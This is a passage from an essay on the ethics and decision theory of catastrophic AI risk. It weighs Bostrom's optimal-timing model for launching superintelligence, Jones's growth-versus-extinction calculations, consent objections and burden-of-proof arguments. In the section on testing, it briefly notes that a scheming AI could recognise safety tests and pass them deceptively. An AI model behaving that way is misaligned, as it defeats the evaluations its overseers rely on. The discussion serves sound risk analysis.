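4. People shouldn't do what they expect to make things worse.

It follows that people shouldn't make AI safer. Cappelen and colleagues present this as a puzzle, in which seemingly sound reasoning leads to a conclusion that is very hard to believe. They ask which premise a supporter of safety work would give up.

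An optimist would deny that failure is certain. Proponents of the argument for risk answer that safety depends on fallible people and devices, which limits its reliability. It also requires increasing precision, whereas a powerful system can do enormous damage without aiming at anything. If AI helps improve safety, protection might keep pace with danger on average, but even a brief lapse could be disastrous. They compare this to Superman and Lex Luthor both growing stronger. Superman may usually be ahead, but the later Luthor first gets the upper hand, the more damage he can do.

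Someone might instead hope to limit the damage after a failure. Cappelen and colleagues reply that repair is even harder than prevention, because it is easy to throw a rock into a pond but hard to undo the ripples. They allow one important exception, for safety measures that also make a failure less harmful. Handles fixed to the rock face would help the climber go higher, but she could also grab them as she fell, so a higher fall might do her less harm. A safety measure like this would make the second premise false.

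The most serious objection to Cappelen and colleagues' argument is that they consider only the first failure. They discuss a terrorist who plans to blow up a village of 2,000 people, then a town of 30,000, then a city of 400,000. Police who can save only the village should obviously do so, even though the first attack will then be on the town. Cappelen and colleagues agree, but think AI may be different because an early disaster could make later ones less likely.

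Whether allowing an early failure saves lives overall depends on how much less likely it makes a later one. Suppose the early failure would kill 20,000 people and the later one 100 million, and that the later failure is otherwise certain. Allowing the early failure would save nearly 100 million lives if it frightened everyone into stopping for good, but it would only add 20,000 deaths if developers carried on. Safety work might also reduce the chance of the later failure. With these numbers, allowing the early failure is better only if it reduces that chance by at least 0.02 percentage points more than the safety work does.

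That margin is tiny, so the main question is whether a small disaster or deliberate safety work does more to prevent a large disaster. The argument leaves out this comparison by assuming that failure is certain whatever anyone does about safety. Cappelen and colleagues also consider that a minor accident might teach people very little, which would make the small disaster less useful too.

Even if the argument succeeds, it doesn't cancel the case for risk, because it depends on AI being dangerous. It applies to measures that let developers build more powerful systems than they otherwise would, as chalk lets the climber go higher. It doesn't apply to measures that restrict development, such as the bans on some AI research and restrictions on hardware that Cappelen and colleagues mention among the policies that might follow. Their argument is most useful as a warning about safety work that mainly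 makes a product good enough to sell, since such work could speed up the development of systems that nobody can control.

### Many gods

Philosophers have long argued about whether one remote possibility can cancel another. Blaise Pascal, a seventeenth-century mathematician, argued that people who are unsure about God should try to believe. If God exists, believers gain infinite happiness, and if not, they lose little. An infinite reward multiplied by any chance above zero is still infinite, so belief is the better bet.

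The many-gods objection to Pascal's wager is that other gods are possible, and some might punish people for believing in Pascal's. The Philosophers' Magazine's *Pascal's Wager* traces the objection to Diderot. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Pascal’s Wager* suggest that the rival could instead be a machine that supplies unlimited pleasure whatever a person believes, and mention a "perverse master" who punishes those who bet on him and rewards those who don't. Philosophers still disagree about how much the objection proves. Duncan's *The Many Gods Objection to Pascal’s Wager* rejects the most ambitious version of the objection but defends another.

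The philosopher Neil Manson raised the same objection to an extreme version of the precautionary principle, the family of rules that call for protective action against serious harm before anyone has established it. *The Lack of Clarity in the Precautionary Principle* (Turner and Hartzell, 2004) explains that his target was a "catastrophe principle" that requires a remedy whenever an activity could possibly cause a catastrophe. The objection is that the remedy could possibly cause one too. *Pascalian Wagering and Catastrophic Risk* (Rendall, 2017), a workshop draft, repeats Manson's climate change example: cutting emissions might cause a worldwide depression, which might bring militarists to power, who might start a nuclear war.

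This is a good objection to anyone who wants to stop AI merely because it could kill everyone. Stopping AI could also kill everyone, for instance by leaving people without the medicine they would need to survive a future plague.

The many-gods objection is much weaker once people use probabilities. Rendall points out that even human extinction would be a finite loss, so it matters which choice is more likely to cause it. Suppose extinction counts as a loss of a million units, and that building a certain AI has a 5% chance of causing it while not building it has a 0.1% chance. The expected losses are 50,000 and 1,000, so the two dangers don't come close to cancelling. If the loss were infinite, both expected losses would be infinite and couldn't be compared. An optimist who uses the objection against a 5% estimate therefore has to show that not building the AI is about as dangerous, not just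 describe how it might lead to extinction.

Turner and Hartzell discuss how much evidence a precautionary rule requires before it applies. The rule Manson criticizes requires almost none, so any imaginable disaster triggers it. Requiring some evidence rules out the perverse gods, but requiring too much makes the rule useless in the uncertain cases it was meant for. They also quote the philosopher Hans Jonas, who thought people should give "greater heed" to prophecies of doom than to prophecies of bliss. Jonas would have refused to let equally good arguments cancel, but Turner and Hartzell complain that he never explained how much greater the heed should be.

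### When unknown effects balance

In *Cluelessness*, the philosopher Hilary Greaves asks when people can ignore consequences they can't foresee. Her example is helping an old lady across the road. This slightly delays both people, which delays others they meet and eventually changes which children other people conceive. One of those children's descendants might be a murderous dictator in the twenty-second century.

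The good and bad effects probably won't actually cancel. If each effect is equally likely to add one unit of good or take one away, the total after 100 independent effects will typically be about 8 units from zero, and after 10,000 effects about 80. The unforeseen consequences of helping the old lady will almost certainly be far larger than the benefit to her.

But they do cancel in expectation, before anyone knows how things will turn out. For every story in which helping her leads to a dictator, there is an exactly matching story in which *not* helping her does. Nothing favours either story, so Greaves thinks a person should give them the same probability. She defends a limited principle of indifference, since the paradoxes show that the principle fails as a universal rule, but it still works where the possibilities match exactly.

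In other cases, which Greaves calls complex, there are reasons to think that one option's unforeseen effects will tend to be much better, different reasons to think the same of the other option, and no clear way to weigh them. Her example is a charity that gives out bed nets to protect children from malaria. Saving children probably changes the size of the future population, and there are serious arguments that a larger population would be good and serious arguments that it would be bad. These arguments aren't symmetrical, and Greaves denies that people must give a claim a 50% chance whenever the arguments for and against it are inconclusive.

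*The Cluelessness Objection Revisited* (2019) argues that her distinction between simple and complex cases fails, and that cluelessness is a bigger problem than she believes. If so, cancellation would be harder still to justify, since even the dictator stories might not balance each other.

The main arguments about catastrophic AI risk are complex in Greaves's sense. Pessimists argue from the difficulty of knowing what training produces, and optimists argue from engineers' record of fixing faults. Each argument gives a specific reason that has no exact counterpart on the other side. A person who can't decide between them may therefore have no single probability, and Greaves considers representing such a person by a set of probabilities.

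Suppose a regulator can only narrow the chance of catastrophe to between 2% and 30%, and would block a project if the chance were above 10%. The regulator should allow the project at 2% and block it at 30%. Greaves describes a liberal rule that permits an option unless some other option is better at every probability in the range, so the regulator may either allow or block the project. She also describes a restrictive rule that permits an option only if no other option is better at *any* probability in the range, so the regulator may do neither. The arguments haven't cancelled under either rule. If they had, the two options would be exactly tied, and making the project slightly more profitable would break the tie, but a small extra profit wouldn't help this regulator decide.

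### What cancellation requires

An optimistic argument refutes the form of a pessimistic one if it copies every step the original depends on and reaches a conclusion that is known to be false or is incompatible with the original one. Belrose and Pope's parallel refutes an argument that only counts possibilities, but not one that weights each possibility by how likely training is to produce it.

Evidence for and against catastrophe cancels only if it bears on the same question with equal strength. Suppose AI systems are three times as likely to escape from test environments if AI is going to cause a catastrophe as if it isn't, and developers are three times as likely to succeed in fixing the faults responsible if it isn't. Someone who learns that both have happened, and has no reason to think the two likelihood ratios affect each other, is left with their original estimate of the risk, whether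 that was 1% or 40%. A cure for cancer could offset the escapes as the repairs do only if it, too, were less likely in a world heading for catastrophe.

Expected gain and expected loss cancel only if probability multiplied by size is equal for both. If catastrophe has a 20% chance and flourishing a 40% chance, and ordinary futures count as zero, the two cancel when catastrophe would be exactly twice as bad as flourishing would be good. If catastrophe would be ten times as bad, the expected loss is five times the expected gain. The comparison must also be between building the system and not building it. A disaster that is equally likely either way does not affect the decision, however bad it would be.

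## Weighing the size of the benefit against the chance of catastrophe

If nobody ever builds a superintelligence, everyone now alive will still die, most of them from disease or old age. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, counts those deaths as part of the harm of not building one. Yudkowsky and Soares warn that if anyone builds it, everyone dies, and Bostrom replies that one could equally maintain that "if nobody builds it, everyone dies". About 170,000 people die every day, and he thinks a superintelligence could prevent most of these deaths by curing diseases and reversing ageing.

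Some opponents of building superintelligence compare it to playing Russian roulette. Bostrom compares it to a bypass operation for a patient with severe heart disease. The patient might die during surgery, but has only months to live without it. Whether to operate, and when, depends on how dangerous the surgery is, how long the patient would live afterwards, and whether a better surgeon may soon be available.

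The two slogans use "everyone dies" to describe different events. Yudkowsky and Soares mean that everyone dies at about the same time and humanity ends, while Bostrom means that people die one by one and leave children behind. Bostrom deliberately ignores this difference because his paper takes a person-affecting view, which counts only effects on people who already exist. He leaves the impersonal view, which also counts people who might live later, for future work.

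### The simple model

Bostrom assumes that people have 40 years left on average without superintelligence. With it, he supposes that medicine could keep everyone's yearly chance of dying at the level of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country, about 0.07%. Average remaining life would then be 1 ÷ 0.0007, or about 1,400 years. If launching a superintelligence has a probability *x* of killing everyone at once, it raises life expectancy when:

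(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40

*x* < 1 − 40/1,400 ≈ 97%

This calculation uses the regulator's threshold formula again, with a possible gain of 1,360 years and a possible loss of 40. At a 96% risk, people would exchange 40 years for a 4% chance of 1,400 years, or 56 years on average.

The general version also allows for a change in the quality of life. Launching at once is better than never launching if:

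*x* < 1 − (*q*₀*m*₁) / (*q*₁*m*₀)

Here *m*₀ is the yearly risk of death without superintelligence and *m*₁ is the yearly risk after a successful launch. The quality of a year of life is *q*₀ before the launch and *q*₁ after it. When the yearly risk of death is constant, average remaining life is 1 divided by that risk, so *m*₀ is 1/40 and *m*₁ is 1/1,400. If life after the launch is also twice as good, the limit rises from 97.1% to 98.6%.

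The limit falls sharply if the medical gain is smaller. If superintelligence added only 20 years, *m*₁ would be 1/60 and the limit would be 1 − 40/60, or 33%. The LEAP panel forecast almost 16 extra years with rapid AI progress and about six with slow progress, which is closer to this case than to 1,400 years. If those gains carried over directly to people with 40 years left, they would live another 46 years with slow progress or 56 with rapid progress, and the limit would be about 18%. The 97% figure depends on superintelligence curing ageing, which the panel was not asked about.

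The model also assumes that everyone receives the treatment. If only one person in 20 did, average remaining life after a successful launch would be 108 years and the limit would be 63%. The other 19 would then face a large risk of death and gain nothing.

### How long to wait

Besides launching the system now or never, people can wait while researchers make it safer, but some will die in the meantime. Bostrom assumes that each year, safety work removes a fixed proportion of the remaining risk and one person in 40 dies of other causes.

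Suppose the risk of catastrophe is 20% and a year's work removes a tenth of it. Waiting a year raises the chance of success from 80% to 82%, a relative increase of 2.5%. But 2.5% of the people who might have benefited die during that year, so the two effects roughly balance. If the risk is 50%, waiting a year raises the chance of success from 50% to 55%, so it is clearly worthwhile. If the risk is 5%, the chance rises only from 95% to 95.5%, and waiting does more harm than good.

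In the exact version, people should launch once the risk has fallen to:

(*m*₀ − *m*₁) / (*m*₀ + *r*)

If safety work removes a fraction *g* of the risk each year, the rate of safety progress is *r* = −ln(1 − *g*). When *g* is 10%, the formula for acceptable risk gives 18.6%, however dangerous the system was at the start. People who start with a 99% risk should therefore wait about 16 years and then accept the same 18.6% risk as people who started at 20%.

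These are the waiting times for several starting risks:

| Risk removed each year | Start at 5% | Start at 20% | Start at 50% | Start at 95% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Launch now | Launch now | Launch now | Launch now |
| 1% | Launch now | Launch now | Launch now | 31 years |
| 10% | Launch now | 8 months | 9.4 years | 15.5 years |
| 50% | 7 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.8 years |
| 90% | 8 months | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 2 years |

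(*Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* gives 14.3 years for the 31-year entry, but that figure doesn't match the paper's own formula.) Waits are longest when progress is slow but useful, because researchers soon finish most of the work if progress is very fast, and people have nothing to wait for if there is none.

Replacing the 1,400 years, which critics called arbitrary, with a million moves the launch point only from 18.6% to 19.2%. The assumed death rate matters much more. Losing one person in 40 each year would mean about 200 million deaths a year worldwide, but the actual figure of 170,000 a day comes to about 62 million a year, or roughly 0.75% of the population. Most people alive today are young enough that their deaths are decades away. With a yearly death rate of 0.75%, people should wait until the risk falls to about 6%. The correction shrinks over a long wait because today's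 population grows older, but Bostrom's constant rate overstates deaths in the first few years of waiting about threefold.

### Impatience, better lives and dislike of risk

The calculation so far gives a year of life in the year 3000 the same weight as next year. Bostrom also considers people who care less about the distant future, and uses a discount rate of 3% a year as his middle case. At that rate, a year of life 23 years from now counts about half as much as a year now. An expected 1,400 years is then worth about 33 present years, and an expected 40 years is worth about 18. This lowers the limit in the simple model from 97% to about 44%.

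Discounting can also change the best choice from launching immediately to waiting a long time. With a 50% starting risk, the best wait becomes 29 years if safety progress is 1% a year, and 142 years if it is 0.1% a year. After 142 years, nearly all the people whose interests the model counts would be dead, so in practice this means never launching.

The effect is different if life after the launch is much better as well as longer, because impatient people also want the better life to start soon. If it is twice as good, the 29-year wait drops to zero. But even an infinitely good life wouldn't always justify an immediate launch. With 3% discounting and a tenth of the risk disappearing each year, people should still wait if the risk is above about 34%, since by rushing they might lose that life altogether.

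Most people would also refuse a coin toss that would either double their remaining years or kill them now. Bostrom represents this by giving each additional year of life less value than the one before, using estimates from health economics. With discounting, a doubled quality of life and 10% yearly safety progress, this lengthens the wait before launch from 6.7 to 8.4 years when the starting risk is 50%. When the starting risk is 20%, the wait goes from zero to about 13 months. The changes are modest, partly because discounting has already removed most of the value of distant years.

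### Moving fast and then pausing

A steady rate of safety progress is unrealistic. Before anyone has a system ready to launch, researchers have to study weaker ones and guess which lessons will carry over. Once they have the real system, they can examine it in confinement and use it to help with the research. Bostrom therefore expects a "safety windfall" at that point, with very rapid progress for weeks or months and fast progress for about another year. He expects progress to slow after that as researchers run out of easier problems.

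In this model, the best plan is often to reach the necessary capability quickly and then pause for a few months or years before full deployment. Bostrom calls this "swift to harbor, slow to berth". Speeding up the earlier stage can even be worthwhile, because it brings forward the period when safety work achieves the most. There would be less reason to hurry if the safety gains from that period were small, and they would be smaller if the system were already too dangerous to study safely, as MIRI fears.

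A fixed pause is worse than a plan that responds to evidence. Bostrom models a series of tests in which a system's chance of failing each test equals its chance of causing catastrophe. The testers initially consider seven risk levels from 1% to 99% equally likely, with an average of 50%. A single pass before any safety work would lower that average to about 20%. The testers launch early if the system keeps passing and wait longer if it keeps failing.

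Passing one test is strong evidence that a system is safe only if dangerous systems fail tests as often as they would cause disasters. A schemer that recognised the tests would fail them less often. Researchers would therefore need evidence that the tests can catch systems that are trying to pass.

Nobody controls the launch date as directly as Bostrom assumes in his models. He lists more than a dozen ways a pause could go wrong. It could come too early and make people unwilling to pause again, or drive the work to less careful countries and secret military projects. Chips and algorithms could keep improving during the pause and cause a sudden jump in AI capabilities when development resumes. A temporary pause could also become permanent. He prefers that the leading developer use some of its lead for extra precautions, since such a pause ends when a competitor catches up. But he admits that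 the present leaders are only months ahead, which would leave little time for the longer pauses that come out best in his models.

### Killing most people to save the rest

In a footnote, Bostrom allows the probability of catastrophe to stand for the expected fraction of the population that dies. A critic pointed out that the simple model therefore doesn't distinguish between a 97% chance that everyone dies and a plan that certainly kills 97% of people and gives the rest 1,400 years each. Both raise average life expectancy from 40 years to 42, but almost everyone would find the plan monstrous.

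Bostrom replied that the model shows only what would increase life expectancy under its assumptions, not that a 97% risk is acceptable. He added that killing people chosen by lottery may be morally different from allowing a technology to go ahead, and that people who care about equality could object to a world where a few live for centuries after the rest have died.

His reply is fair about the 97% figure, but the later models also treat the two cases alike. In the timing model, a risk that starts at 50% and falls by 5% a year is still 32% when people launch. The distinction between killing people and allowing them to die is also doubtful when a company knowingly launches a system that might kill everyone. The gamble is also worse than the lottery in one way, because the lottery's survivors could have children and rebuild, whereas losing the gamble would probably leave nobody alive.

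### Longer lives without superintelligence

People might live much longer without superintelligence if medicine learned to slow ageing. Bostrom thinks that if people became confident that the rate of ageing would fall by 90% within five years, it might make sense to wait 50 years for a much safer launch, since most people alive today could expect to survive until then.

Suppose ordinary medicine raised average remaining life from 40 years to 200. If the risk of catastrophe started at 20% and fell by a tenth each year, the timing formula would put the best wait before launch at about 16 years instead of eight months. The risk at launch would then be about 4% instead of 18.6%.

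Critics objected that Bostrom models several rates of safety progress in detail but never estimates the chance of a medical breakthrough against ageing. He answered that progress against ageing has been slow and that treatments would have to reach people all over the world. He also thought that AI short of superintelligence might speed up the research, which would be another reason to pause late rather than early. That is plausible, but it also weakens the case for hurrying. If weaker AI can provide a large part of the medical benefit, that part should not count as a reason to take the larger risk of building superintelligence.

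A successful launch might also go badly for most people. Some critics fear that whoever controls the AI could keep everyone else in permanent servitude. The model's worst outcome is early death, so it omits this possibility. If there were a 10% chance of a future as bad as the 1,400-year life is good, the highest acceptable risk of extinction would fall from 97% to 77%.

### Children, strangers and the survival of humanity

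A grandmother might want superintelligence soon for her own sake but delayed for the sake of her grandchildren, who have more years to lose. Bostrom thinks such concerns roughly cancel, because grandchildren also want their grandparents to live.

That answer covers only relatives who already exist. Many people also want humanity to continue after everyone they know is dead. In the online discussion of the paper, Bostrom said that addressing this preference would require the impersonal analysis he had postponed. He also argued that governments act more to benefit their present citizens than to give equal weight to everyone who might ever live. For instance, they spend far more on current services than on managing nuclear waste.

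He is probably right about governments, but people can care less about the future without being indifferent to it. Even limited concern changes the result substantially. With a 20% starting risk and 10% yearly progress, the best wait for people who think only of themselves is eight months. If they would give up a tenth of their own life expectancy for the sake of later generations, they could wait nearly 11 years, by which time the risk would be about 6%.

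Another objection is that the same reasoning could have justified a disastrous gamble in the past. Suppose a medieval alchemist had offered everyone then alive a one-in-30 chance of living for 1,400 years, with death for all if it failed. For people with 40 years left, the offer would have raised remaining life expectancy to almost 47 years. If they had accepted, there would very probably be nobody alive today. Bostrom doesn't claim that the person-affecting view is the whole of morality. He told critics that it might be one voice in a "moral parliament", where several ethical views share influence, and that working out what each view implies is useful. The alchemist example is a good reason not to give the person-affecting view most of that influence.

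### Consent

In *Full speed ahead!*, the mathematician Olle Häggström writes that Bostrom's paper appalled him, though Bostrom has influenced his thinking about AI as much as almost anyone. He thinks most people would reject even a 1% chance of being killed by AI in 2030 in exchange for the prospect of living to 1,000. He considers it paternalism to answer that these people are confused about their real interests, and he doesn't think that answer can justify gambling with their lives.

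He wants a solid majority of the world's population to give informed consent before anyone builds superintelligence, and he complains that the paper has nothing about consent. He would not require everyone to agree, since that would amount to a total ban.

When another critic said that the surgery comparison left out the patient's wishes, Bostrom replied that the patient makes the final decision and that an analysis can help whoever ends up deciding. But here one operation would affect eight billion patients in very different states of health. Under the timing formula, with safety progress of 10% a year, someone with ten years left would prefer to launch at a 48% risk, while someone with 60 years left would wait until the risk fell to 13%. Bostrom recognises this conflict and argues that a society that gives extra weight to the worst off should launch earlier, because the old, the sick and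 the poor have less to lose.

A majority vote would not fully resolve the conflict either. A young and healthy majority could delay a treatment that others need to survive, and a majority hoping for long lives could impose the risk of extinction on everyone else. Still, Häggström has identified a serious gap, because a patient's right to accept surgery with poor odds doesn't entitle a surgeon to operate on people who refuse.

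Häggström also objects to the way Bostrom limits his conclusions. He regards the passage that adopts the person-affecting view, and leaves the impersonal one for future work, as a "deniability clause" that lets Bostrom answer objections to his reckless recommendations by saying they are only the results of a calculation. Häggström insists that an author is responsible for choosing what to publish now and what to postpone. Bostrom conceded in the discussion that people might quote the paper misleadingly, but said that he had no special talent for staying on message. His caveats are explicit, including one that the paper doesn't by itself support any particular policy. Even so, a reader could easily remember the surgery analogy and forget that it applies to only one of the ethical views he takes seriously.

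### A benefit postponed and a loss that cannot be undone

Bostrom published an outline of the impersonal analysis more than 20 years ago. *Astronomical Waste* (Bostrom, 2003) starts with what seems to be an argument for haste. If people eventually settle other star systems, an enormous number of them could live good lives there. Every second of delay loses the possibility of more than ten trillion lives, even on a conservative estimate that covers only biological humans in the Virgo Supercluster, the collection of galaxies that includes our own.

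Bostrom concludes that utilitarians, who want as much total well-being as possible, should put safety far ahead of speed. Galaxies last for billions of years, while people could realistically change when those galaxies are settled by only years or decades. If a good future would last a billion years, a delay of ten million years would lose 1% of it. Extinction would lose all of it, so reducing the chance of extinction by one percentage point is worth as much as avoiding that delay.

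The 2026 paper is less of a reversal than it looks. Bostrom had already written in 2003 that someone with a person-affecting view should care much more about speed, since people now alive benefit only if the technology arrives before they die. The 2026 paper works out that view in detail, instead of the one he focused on in 2003.

Humanity as a whole can still enjoy a benefit that is delayed, but not if it goes extinct. If a cure for cancer arrives in 2060 instead of 2040, it can help everyone who develops cancer after 2060. But someone who dies of cancer in 2050 never gets it, so for that person the delay is as final as extinction. At the present rate, about 620 million people would die in ten years. Both sides in this dispute can point to an irreversible loss, and they disagree about whether the loss of existing people or of humanity's whole future should count for more.

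Delay has the advantage that people can still launch a superintelligence later, whereas they can't undo the launch of a hostile one. This advantage disappears if a pause turns into a permanent ban. Bostrom counts anything that permanently and drastically curtails humanity's potential as an existential disaster, so he could object to a permanent ban even on the impersonal view.

That view also doesn't justify waiting forever while safety work continues. Suppose other dangers, such as engineered pandemics, have a 0.1% chance of ending humanity each year, and superintelligence would remove them. If the risk from launching superintelligence starts at 20% and falls by a tenth each year, the best time to launch is after about 29 years, when the risk is just under 1%. The same figures gave a wait of eight months when only people alive today counted.

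*Astronomical Waste* is the intellectual basis for the view that AI needs a different kind of analysis from ordinary policy, as opponents of that view recognise in *why i reject the longtermist argument against accelerating*. The argument depends on the future being very large and mostly good, and on people today being able to reduce the risk. Someone who doubts that we can reliably affect the distant future has less reason to let it override 62 million deaths a year. But the case for some delay doesn't require trillions of future people. A moderate concern for humanity's survival was enough to lengthen the delay from eight months to 11 years.

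### Growth against extinction

Much of what optimists hope for is wealth, which may be worth less than longer life to people who are already rich. In *The A.I. Dilemma* (2023), the economist Charles Jones calculates how much extinction risk higher consumption would justify. The answer depends heavily on how quickly extra consumption loses its value as people get richer, which economists represent with a number called gamma (γ). If γ is 1, every doubling of consumption adds the same amount to well-being, however rich people already are. If γ is 2 or more, well-being approaches a ceiling as consumption grows.

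In Jones's first model, each year of running a powerful AI raises consumption by 10% and has a 1% chance of killing everyone. Jones puts the value of a year of life in the United States at about $250,000, roughly six times average yearly consumption. As people get richer, they value staying alive more relative to further income growth. They should stop using the AI when a year of life is worth ten times yearly consumption, because the loss from a 1% chance of death then equals the gain from 10% growth.

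If γ is 1, they stop only after 40 years, when consumption is 55 times as high and they have accepted a one-in-three chance of extinction. If γ is 2, they stop after 4.5 years, with consumption up 57% and a total risk of 4%. If the yearly risk is 2% instead of 1%, they should not use the AI at all, even if γ is 1, so a difference of one percentage point in the estimated risk can change the recommendation from 40 years of use to none.

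Jones then considers a single decision with a single risk. Without AI, consumption grows by 2% a year and people live for 100 years on average. With it, consumption either grows by 10% a year or becomes infinite immediately, and life expectancy either stays at 100 or doubles to 200. The table shows the highest risk of extinction worth accepting:

| γ | 10% growth | 10% growth and doubled lifespans | Infinite consumption | Infinite consumption and doubled lifespans |
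|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35% | 57.2% | 93.4% | 95.1% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 29% | 7.1% | 30.4% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 26.5% | 2.6% | 26.9% |

When γ is 2, even infinite wealth justifies only a 7.1% risk. Well-being today is 6 on Jones's scale and the ceiling is 7, so unlimited consumption makes life only one-sixth better, and ordinary growth would provide half of that gain anyway. Longer life doesn't have this ceiling. Jones explains that reductions in mortality are "in the same units" as the risk of extinction, since both change people's chances of being alive. The health benefits that Amodei describes therefore justify a much larger risk than even a very large rise in income, unless γ is close to 1.

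Giving more weight to the future can lower or raise the acceptable risk in this model, depending on whether lifespans increase. Suppose γ is 2 and consumption becomes infinite. If lifespans stay the same, giving the future more weight lowers the acceptable risk from 7.1% to 3.1%, because extinction would destroy more that people care about. If lifespans also double, it raises the acceptable risk from about 30% to 91%, because every later generation would live longer too and, in this version, the population would keep growing faster. In a simpler example without that extra growth, Jones finds that doubling everyone's lifespan could justify a risk of up to 50%.

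These results seem to contradict *Astronomical Waste* because they assume that people must adopt AI now or never. If people could adopt the same AI 50 years later at a much lower risk, nearly all future generations would still get the longer lives. Jones acknowledges that waiting while safety improves may be best, and that his model leaves this out. *‘The AI Dilemma’* (Houlden, 2024), which summarizes and extends his paper, adds the option of pausing. After correcting a programming error in August 2025, Houlden found that pausing was the best choice in some cases where the original results had shown no pause.

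Jones also treats a 10% chance that everyone dies as no worse than the certain death of 10% of the population. He notes that many people would disagree, and that the acceptable risk could be lower in a model reflecting their view. Bostrom's critic made the same complaint about the footnote.

A large effort on safety can be justified even if only people alive today count. In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, Jones (2025) uses the usual American value of a life, about $10 million. At that value, a person should be willing to pay $100,000 to avoid a 1% risk of death, which is more than a year's average output per person. If the danger is spread over 20 years, this willingness to pay could justify spending 5% of national income a year, depending on how well the spending works. In most of the cases Jones considers, spending at least 1% a year is worthwhile even if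 future generations count for nothing. Someone who accepts Bostrom's reasons for speed therefore also has a strong reason to pay for safety research.

The following assumptions make the most difference to whether people should hurry or wait:

| Question | Favours speed | Favours delay |
|---|---|---|
| Who counts? | Only people now alive | Future generations as well |
| How much longer would people live? | Centuries | A few years or decades |
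| Can medicine extend life without superintelligence? | Not soon | Yes, substantially |
| What is the main benefit? | Longer life, or wealth that keeps its value (γ near 1) | Wealth that quickly loses its value (γ of 2 or more) |
| How much do distant years of life count? | As much as present ones | Much less, unless life after the launch would be far better |
| How large is the risk at launch? | Small | Large |
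| How fast does safety improve? | Hardly at all, or so fast that a short wait is enough | Slowly but steadily |
| Can tests detect a dangerous system? | Yes, and it keeps passing | It fails, or it can fool the tests |
| How dangerous is the world in the meantime? | Other deadly risks are growing | Other risks are low or falling |
| What would a pause do? | Move the work to less careful developers or become permanent | Slow everyone down and end when the system is safe enough |
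| Whose interests come first? | The old, the sick and the poor | The young and healthy |

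## Whether developers must show safety or critics must show danger

People can use Bostrom's and Jones's models to decide when to launch a superintelligence if they know how dangerous it is and how quickly safety work is reducing the danger. Nobody knows either figure well. A government that must answer a company's request for permission therefore needs a rule for cases where the evidence is inconclusive. Arguments for putting the burden of proof on developers or critics address whether to grant permission but provide no evidence about how likely a catastrophe is.

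### Arguments for putting the burden on developers

Häggström's complaint about consent leads to an argument about who owes whom an explanation:

1. Anyone who exposes other people to a serious risk without their agreement owes them a justification.
2. Developers of superintelligence would expose everyone to a risk of death, and hardly anyone has agreed to it.
3. So developers must justify the risk before they take it.

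Drivers also expose pedestrians to a risk of death without asking them. Most people accept this because the risk is small, the law limits it, and nearly everyone benefits from roads. The argument therefore works only if the risk from superintelligence is much larger than the risk from traffic, or less fairly shared, and an optimist will ask for evidence of that. Some supporters reply by splitting the burden. Critics must first give good reason to think that AI of this kind could be dangerous, and each developer must then show that its own system is safe enough. Similarly, the woman in the self-defence case had to offer some evidence before the prosecution had to answer it.

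Developers are also in the best position to find out whether their systems are dangerous:

1. Whoever can get the evidence most cheaply should have to provide it.
2. Developers have the model, the training records and the people who built it, and they can test it before anyone else uses it.
3. So developers should provide the evidence about safety.

If critics had to show danger, developers would have a motive not to look for it. Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, quote legal advice that warns companies about employees who put dangers in writing, because an opposing lawyer could use an engineer's email about a design fault in court. A duty to produce safety evidence weakens this motive, but developers would still want the evidence to look good, so someone independent has to check it. This argument supports only a burden of production, and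 doesn't settle who should lose if a developer tests honestly and the results are unclear.

Another argument appeals to consistency:

1. Makers of new drugs, airliners and nuclear reactors have to show that their products are safe enough before the public uses or lives beside them.
2. Very powerful AI could do at least as much harm.
3. So its developers should have to do the same.

Opponents answer that governments wrote those rules after decades of experience, when engineers already knew how the products failed. The history partly supports them. American drug makers had no general duty to show safety before sale until 1938, after a poisonous medicine had killed about a hundred people. But those deaths also show the danger of waiting for experience, and a society can't learn from a disaster that kills everyone.

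The last argument compares the two possible mistakes:

1. A regulator who wrongly holds back a safe system can approve it later.
2. A regulator who wrongly allows a hostile superintelligence may have no way to withdraw it.
3. So doubt should count against release.

Bostrom would dispute the first premise, since approval comes too late for anyone who has died in the meantime. The second premise applies only to systems that could permanently escape human control. A company can withdraw a faulty chatbot from its own servers within hours, so irreversibility gives little reason to demand much proof of safety from its developer before release.

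### Arguments for putting it on those who would restrict

People who want critics to bear the burden usually start from liberty:

1. The state should leave people free to act unless it has a sufficient reason to stop them.
2. Training an AI system is one of the things people may want to do.
3. So the state must have a sufficient reason before it stops them.

Almost everyone in a liberal society accepts some presumption in favour of liberty. It is strongest for acts that mainly affect the people who choose them, and it weakens as an act endangers others. Someone who wants to keep a tiger in a city flat can't demand that the neighbours first prove it will hurt someone. The two sides disagree about whether training a superintelligence is more like keeping a tiger or writing a book, so they can't use liberty or consent to assign the burden of proof without first taking some view of the danger.

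Restraint can also kill people:

1. Powerful AI could prevent many deaths, so delaying it will cost lives.
2. Anyone who wants a policy that costs lives should show that it will save more.
3. So those who want delay should show that it will save more lives than it costs.

A government that stops a willing company from treating willing patients does more than fail to help them, so supporters of delay can't rely much on the claim that failing to provide a cure is less bad than poisoning someone. But the people who want to build superintelligence also favor a policy that may cause deaths, so the second premise applies to them too. The deaths caused by delay belong in the threshold formula as part of the harm of blocking, but they don't show which side should lose if nobody can estimate the totals.

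A more technical argument is that nobody can prove a negative:

1. No number of tests can show that a system will never cause a catastrophe.
2. Nobody should have to do the impossible.
3. So developers should not have to prove safety.

The argument that developers can't prove their systems safe works only if "safe" means that nothing can go wrong. Aircraft makers show that crashes will be rare enough, not that they are impossible. Critics face a similar difficulty, since nobody can prove that a system that doesn't exist yet will kill people. A disaster would prove them right, but if it were severe enough, it would be too late to act on the evidence.

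### Estimates too unreliable for policy

The most developed argument against restriction is about political legitimacy. Narayanan and Kapoor (2024), in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, hold that a government has to be able to explain its use of power to the people it restricts. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

1. A state should not limit people's freedom because of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject.
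2. Reasonable people can reject any particular estimate of the risk of extinction from AI.
3. So a state should not restrict AI development because of such estimates.

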